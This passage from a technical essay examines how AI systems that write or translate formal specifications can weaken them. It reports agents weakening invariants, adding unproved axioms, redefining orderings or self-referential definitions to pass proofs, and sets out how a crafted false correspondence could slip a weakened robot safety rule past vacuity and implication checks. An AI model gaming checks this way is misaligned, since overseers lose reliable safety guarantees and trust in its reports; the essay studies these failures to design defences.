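A certificate of weakness is a second program that also verifies against the specification, together with an input on which the two programs give different outputs. One method in the study computes how many rungs must be added to a ladder so that no step is too high. Its specification requires only that the answer is not negative. The certificate contains a program that always returns 0 and an input with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1. The original program returns 462 for this input. The benchmark that included this method had labelled its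 specification strong.

A certificate of strength is a proof. The tool writes a short program that calls the method twice with equal inputs, and Dafny has to prove that the results are equal. Dafny may use only the method's specification for this, not its code. If Post(x, y) means that the "then" clause allows output y for input x, the proof establishes that, for every x that the "if" clause covers,

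Post(x, y₁) ∧ Post(x, y₂) → y₁ = y₂

The specification therefore allows at most one output, and it allows at least one because the original program verifies. The tool also runs the same "assert false" check as Certora's verifier to detect an "if" clause that excludes every input.

DafnyCert tries the proof of strength first. If that fails, it looks for a second program by mutating the original with 12 kinds of change. If a mutant verifies, DafnyCert runs it on up to 200 inputs. One kind of change replaces the whole method with one that returns default values, such as 0. In a sample of 404 weak specifications for which mutation had produced evidence, this change alone was enough to produce it for 73%.

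A separate validator then checks every certificate. It confirms that the method and its specification are unchanged and that the certificate contains no unproved assumptions, then runs Dafny again. These checks don't depend on who produced the certificate, so a mistake in the search can lose a valid certificate but cannot make an invalid one pass. The guarantee depends on the validator, Dafny, and the assumption that the method always gives the same output for the same input.

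Silva and colleagues applied DafnyCert to 3,910 methods from two benchmarks, and it certified 91.3% of them automatically. They completed four of the remaining certificates by hand and had an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 write the other 336, for about $90. The validator accepted them all. Of the specifications, 587 were strong and 3,323 were weak. In one benchmark's single-method files, 252 of the 359 specifications labelled strong were weak. The human annotators who labelled the other benchmark had also called 19 weak specifications strong.

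Silva and colleagues used the certified labels to test how well a mutation score predicts strength. They looked at 324 methods that DafnyCert had scored but could not certify by itself, and predicted that a specification was weak if it accepted any mutant. The predictions were barely better than chance, and their correlation with the certified labels was only 0.10. Of the 72 strong specifications, 61 accepted at least one mutant, because some mutants behave like the original. This rule also missed 21 weak specifications, which rejected every mutant. A cut-off score of 83% would have raised the correlation to 0.70, but Silva and colleagues chose that cut-off using the certified labels. These methods were the hardest in the collection, so a mutation score may predict strength better on ordinary ones.

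### What would DafnyCert say about a safety property?

By this definition, P is weak because it allows the robot to be either stopped or slow when a person is near. The exact translation Q and the faulty translation N are also weak, so the label doesn't distinguish Q from N. The certificate for Q might describe a robot that stops where the original slows down, which is harmless.

A narrower "if" clause can even turn a weak specification into a strong one, because the definition of "strong" ignores inputs the clause doesn't cover. For example, the contract "if a person is in front, then the robot is stopped" is strong because it allows exactly one speed in every case it covers, but it allows any speed when people are only behind the robot.

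A strength certificate can still help when a contract does fix every output. Suppose N allows exactly one output for each input it covers, and the current program satisfies both N and P. Then N allows only the program's output, which P also allows, so N cannot be weaker than P on these inputs. The engineer only has to check that N covers every input that P covered.

For other safety properties, the engineer could still use a certificate, but with different contents. To show that N is weaker, the certificate would contain a controller that verifies against N and a trace of that controller that P forbids under the correspondence. For revision A, the controller could be one that slows down only for people in front, and the trace could be a single fast step with somebody behind the robot. To show that N is no weaker, the certificate would contain an implication proof, the correspondence, and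 the background facts the proof uses, so that a reviewer can rerun the proof and inspect the correspondence and the facts.

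## Do the checks hold when an AI system writes the translation?

Language models already write specifications for small programs about as well as experts do, provided they have tests to guide them. Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations*, stripped 110 Dafny programs of their specifications and proof hints, leaving the code, a comment in English and some tests. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 then wrote new ones, using the verifier's error messages to repair their attempts. The verifier accepted their versions for 108 programs. Faria and colleagues compared the specifications by hand and judged 106 of the 110 logically equivalent to those experts had written.

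The tests in this study check the contract as well as the code, because Dafny has to prove each test's expected answer from the method's contract alone. A contract that is too weak therefore fails the test even if the code is correct. In 7 of the 165 failed attempts that Faria and colleagues examined, the code verified and only the tests exposed a weak or missing "then" clause.

The four specifications that differed from the experts' were all too strong. In one, the comment allowed any position where an item occurs in a list, but the contract required the first. The other three had "if" clauses that were too broad, which made the contracts stronger by covering more cases. All four would pass a "no weaker" test. Faria and colleagues exposed them with statements that should be unprovable, such as "the search returns position 0" for a list that has the item at positions 0 and 3. Claude Opus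 4.5 then corrected all four.

These conditions were favourable because the programs averaged 23 lines and the tests recorded the intended behaviour. Faria and colleagues still advise people to inspect the results, because a model may bypass the checks, for example by inserting an unproved assumption.

### Specifications that follow faulty code

In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three language models a description of a task and a C program for it, without revealing whether the program was correct. The program was incorrect in 903 cases, so a faithful specification should have failed verification. The models produced 1,730 syntactically valid specifications for these programs, and 185 of them passed.

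Wang and colleagues classified 74 of the 185 as weak, meaning too loose to exclude the program's wrong outputs, and the other 111 as misled, meaning they described what the faulty code does. The classification relied on running test cases and agreed only moderately with human judgment, but in a sample of 150 specifications, people also found more misled ones (48) than weak ones (27). The models ran with their thinking mode off, so they might do better with it on.

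In the robot example, the code could easily mislead a model translating the specification. Suppose the new controller slows down only for people in front. A model that sees this controller while restating P = G(near → ¬fast) may write N = G(near_front → ¬fast) to match the code. The verifier then finds that the controller satisfies N but violates the exact translation, Q = G((near_front ∨ near_rear) → ¬fast).

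Even when the code is correct, a specification that copies it can be easier to verify than one that follows the program's description. One of Wang and colleagues' programs counts the cells in a diamond-shaped figure that grows by one layer at a time. When GPT-5.5 saw only the code, it copied the formula 2n(n−1) + 1 into the specification, and the verifier completed the proof immediately. When it also saw the description, it followed the description and defined the count layer by layer, and the verifier could not complete the proof. Across the three models, 22.7% of specifications for correct programs verified when the models saw only the code, compared with 18.5% when they also saw the description.

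Cheng, Su and colleagues (2026) report in *Specula* that, in their experience, agents rewarded for matching expected traces may weaken invariants or alter the model to get a match. They don't say how often this happens. Their system, also called Specula, uses agents to write models and invariants for existing software and has found 249 bugs in 48 open-source systems.

It can be hard to tell an improper weakening from a legitimate one. For one database, Specula generated the invariant that every committed entry is in durable storage, but for MongoDB it generated a weaker invariant, which requires only that the entry is in the server's in-memory log. The revision history showed that MongoDB's developers had deliberately given up the stronger guarantee for speed. An agent that loosened the rule until it matched the code could have produced the same formula. Specula therefore requires agents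 to cite a source for each invariant, such as a comment or a code change. For a safety rule, a code change would be poor evidence, because it shows that somebody changed the behaviour but not that anyone responsible for safety agreed.

### Restating a specification for a changed model

No published experiment appears to have tested whether an AI system weakens a safety specification when translating it into a revised world model. *SysMoBench* (2025), a benchmark for AI-written models of real software, includes a similar translation step. Each software model has its own variable names, so a language model adapts template invariants to them. The prompt includes instructions to preserve the original guarantees "without weakening the property", to use only variables that the software model contains, and to express the same property as the original. The last instruction would be impossible to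 follow after a change like revision B, which merges slow and fast into moving.

The missing experiment would need pairs of models with a known correspondence and a specification for the first model in each pair. A solver could then check every translation against the original. The experimenters could give the verifier's feedback to only some of the translators and measure whether the feedback leads to weaker translations.

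The verification of xv6, a small teaching operating system, provides some evidence about large revisions. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) report that Claude Code agents wrote most of the 1.6 million lines of definitions and proofs in 102 days. Kaashoek and Zeldovich asked one agent to add the identity of the current hardware thread to every statement about execution, so that proofs could follow a process from one processor core to another. The agent started rewriting every specification and proof and never converged. Several other large changes failed similarly. Each time, Kaashoek and Zeldovich discarded the work and started again with a more precise goal.

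The revision most like a change of world model allowed a core to briefly see an outdated value of a memory location, whereas every core had previously seen the latest value. An agent spent about two days revising its plan for porting the proofs about one cache, and kept finding new problems. Two other agents then reviewed the plan, and the three exchanged drafts about ten times over a few hours. The first agent then finished the proofs in about two hours.

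Later, an agent ported the whole project from one proof language, Rocq, to another, Lean, with much less supervision. It found that the Lean version of the hardware model had changed the meaning of "and". In the original, "A and B" skips B if A is false, but the Lean version ran B anyway, including any side effects. Revision C, which redefines near as "within 1 metre", similarly keeps a symbol but changes its meaning.

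None of these cases included a test of whether the agents' new specifications were weaker than the old ones. The failures that Kaashoek and Zeldovich describe were mostly obvious because the agents got stuck. A translator that quietly weakened a rule would still finish on time, so that failure would be harder to notice.

A translation may also depend on how somebody happened to write the new model. In *EquivSVA*, Aditi (2026) wrote each of 24 circuit behaviours as four different circuits that provably give the same outputs for the same inputs. A small, older language model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, wrote assertions about each circuit's inputs and outputs. For 14 of the 24 behaviours, the number of assertions that held differed between equivalent circuits. Random sampling did not cause this, because the language model always chose its most likely output. The experiment doesn't identify the cause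 or show whether current models have the same problem. The assertions that held were also mostly weak. When Aditi tested them on altered circuits, they detected the alteration in only 16 of 279 checks.

### Passing the checks with a weaker specification

An AI system can weaken a rule without intending to. If a program requests new translations until one passes, or if training rewards translations that pass, the process favours any weakening that the checks miss.

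Vacuity detection catches some crude weakenings. Suppose the translator adds an exception to make its rule easier to satisfy:

G((near_front ∧ doorway) → ¬fast)

If the controller still slows down for everybody in front, this formula is vacuous, because replacing doorway with "true" gives G(near_front → ¬fast), which also passes. The same happens if the translator adds an alternative to the "then" clause that the controller never needs. But the vacuity check misses the omission of near_rear from the rule, because no replacement inside N can restore it. A translator rewarded for passing the check would therefore learn to omit conditions instead of adding exceptions. If it could also change the controller, it could make the robot drive fast at people outside doorways, which would make even the formula with the exception non-vacuous.

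The implication check has no such gap if the correspondence is true. If the translator writes the correspondence too, it can choose one that suits N. The obvious choice is near ↔ near_front, but recorded deliveries would contradict it whenever somebody stood only behind the robot. The following correspondence is harder to detect:

near ↔ (near_front ∨ (near_rear ∧ ¬fast))

The false correspondence counts a person behind the robot as near only while the robot is not fast. N then implies P, because being fast with somebody only behind the robot no longer counts as a violation. The correspondence also passes all three guards against an empty comparison. As long as the robot obeys the old rule, it is never fast with somebody behind it, so the correspondence agrees with the sensor values at every step, however many ordinary deliveries are recorded. To catch the error, an engineer would have to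 stage a fast run with a dummy behind the robot, or forbid the definition of near from mentioning speed. Such a ban is reasonable because near describes the robot's surroundings.

During the development of *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent wrote a definition that referred to its own success condition. *Vero* is a benchmark in which agents write programs in Lean and prove that they meet fixed specifications. One task was to compute the cost of the cheapest route through a network. The agent defined the function as any value that the specification accepts, which made the proof trivial, and then attached an ordinary route-finding algorithm for the computer to run. The specification was unchanged, and the outputs matched the reference program's on 20,440 generated networks, so comparing outputs would not have revealed the trick. According to Ye and colleagues, a stronger specification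 would not have helped either, as long as it allowed only one correct answer.

A translator could also add a convenient background fact, such as "nobody walks behind the robot". An agent verifying xv6 did something similar. Its proof failed because of a bug it hadn't noticed, so it changed the kernel's code and added an axiom, a statement that the prover accepts without proof.

A translator can easily fit a finite set of tests once it knows them. *Bounded Loops* gives figures for a related problem, defects in the automated checks that decide whether an AI agent has finished a task. Many of these checks were vacuous, meaning that deleting what they were supposed to check would satisfy them. One required a set of accounts to balance and every transaction to have a category, so an agent could pass by deleting all the transactions. Mutation testing found 47 defects in the checks for 57 tasks,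 though this count doesn't give the share of checks that were vacuous. Thirty-four of the defects were wrongful acceptances, including 14 that remained after a partial repair.

After further repairs, the checks accepted none of 171 mutants that had lost all their meaningful content. The experimenters then tested the same checks on a new kind of mutant that kept the structure of a piece of work but removed its substance, such as a document with headings and no text. The checks accepted 14 of 60 (23.3%, 95% confidence interval 14.4% to 35.4%). The earlier result was therefore evidence only that the repairs covered the first kind of mutant.

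For the robot, suppose every test trace with a person behind it also has the robot driving backwards. The following formula rejects them all:

G((near_front ∨ (reverse ∧ near_rear)) → ¬fast)

It still allows the robot to drive off fast when somebody is directly behind it, which P forbade. Generating the test traces from the new specification would be worse. *Bounded Loops* describes a check for invented legal citations that built its search pattern from a list of known law reports, so it missed citations to any report not on the list. A generator guided by the "if" clause of N would similarly miss cases that the clause doesn't cover.

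Cheng and colleagues combine two checks to prevent this kind of fitting. The model must allow the traces recorded from the real software, which prevents it from being too strict. Model checking must find no reachable state that violates an invariant, which prevents the model from being too loose. But an agent can satisfy both checks by weakening an invariant. Specula confirms each bug it reports by reproducing it in the real software, but this doesn't reveal bugs it missed because of a weakened invariant.

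### Dividing the work

These problems are easier to prevent if the translator writes only N. The other inputs to the comparison can come from elsewhere:

| Input | Author | Can the translator read it? |
|---|---|---|
| P and every definition it uses | unchanged from before the revision | yes |
| Correspondence | a second author, who does not see N | yes |
| Permitted background facts | fixed before anybody writes N | yes |
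| Forbidden traces for testing N | a third author, who does not see N | no |

The translator can safely read a true correspondence, because it helps in writing a correct translation but cannot make a weak one pass. The test traces have to stay hidden from the translator because they are only a sample, and a weak translation could be written to fit them.

Early in the xv6 project, a function's specification, its proof and the definitions they shared were all in one file. Agents often changed the specification to make the proof easier, or redefined terms to weaken a "then" clause. Putting specifications and proofs in separate files made it clear to the agents what they were supposed to leave alone. Vero enforces the separation with a grader that copies only the agent's permitted sections into a fresh copy of the task, which discards any changes to the specifications.

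Protecting the text of P is not enough if an agent can change what its symbols mean. Ye and colleagues describe a short Lean declaration that replaces the ordinary ordering of numbers with one in which every comparison is true. It affects every specification that uses the ordering, including those in protected files. The robot's rule would need the opposite trick, an ordering in which every comparison is false. If near is defined as "distance < 2", that ordering would make near false everywhere. Vero therefore also uses fixed rules and a language model judge to screen the declarations that agents add.

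The acceptance rules also have to be outside the translator's control. Vero accepts only proofs that rely on Lean's three standard axioms or on others the benchmark's curators approved in advance. Under this rule it rejected 368 results. Most of them used a legitimate command that computes an answer with the compiler instead of having Lean's proof checker confirm it, so a strict rule also rejects some honest work.

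A translator should also be able to report that the task is impossible. Ye and colleagues let agents submit a proof that no program can satisfy a specification, which exposed several errors in their benchmark. After revision B, the translator could submit a proof that no exact translation exists. People could then decide whether to accept the stricter rule or restore the distinction between slow and fast. Without this option, a translator rewarded for a working robot has a reason to submit the lax rule.

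Wang and colleagues tried having one model work in two steps instead of using separate authors. The model first worked out the specification from the description alone and saw the code only afterwards. On faulty programs, the number of successes across the three models barely changed, from 676 to 680 out of 2,709. Adding rounds of repair, with feedback from the verifier and a language model as judge, raised the number to 799. Because the same model performed both steps, it could still adjust its answer to the faulty code in the second.

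The evidence for separate test authors is more encouraging. In *Bounded Loops*, five AI agents saw a task's purpose and a correct result, but not the check. They had to alter the result so that it met the literal requirement but defeated its purpose. Their 38 alterations exposed 16 defects. Four of these were in a check that required every program module to have a test. The mechanical mutants could not test that check because they changed only one file at a time.

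Separate authors can still make the same mistake. If copies of one model write the translation and the correspondence, the same misreading of near as "in front" may appear in both. *Bounded Loops* acknowledges that keeping a worker and its checker apart doesn't make their errors independent. It also proves that adding an AI reviewer, however bad its judgment, cannot increase the number of wrongful acceptances if a translation needs both the reviewer's approval and a passed implication check. The reviewer can increase that number if its approval can replace the implication check, for instance when the solver times out.

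Human review is most valuable for the correspondence. This may also be the hardest part for AI systems, since the connector that plays this role in SpecGuard caused most of the wrong verdicts that its developers audited. If the solver proves that N and the correspondence imply P, reviewers can check whether protection was lost by reading the correspondence, the background facts and any changed definitions, without reading N.

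Kaashoek and Zeldovich similarly did not have to thoroughly audit their project's roughly 85,000 lines of specifications for individual functions, because a final theorem about the whole system depends on them. If a function's specification is too weak for the rest of the proof, the proof of the final theorem fails. People have to trust only the definitions behind that theorem's statement, which come to 4,627 lines plus the standard model of the processor.

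None of these studies measured how reliably people notice a false correspondence, but the xv6 work shows that people can overlook a flawed theorem. At one stage, the theorem about recovering files after a crash assumed that every restart began with a fresh copy of the original disk, so it did not cover files that a crash might have damaged. An agent had written in the project notes that the theorem was vacuous, but the remark was one item in a long list of technical details that Kaashoek and Zeldovich had not read in full. They found out only when they asked an agent whether all the projects were finished.
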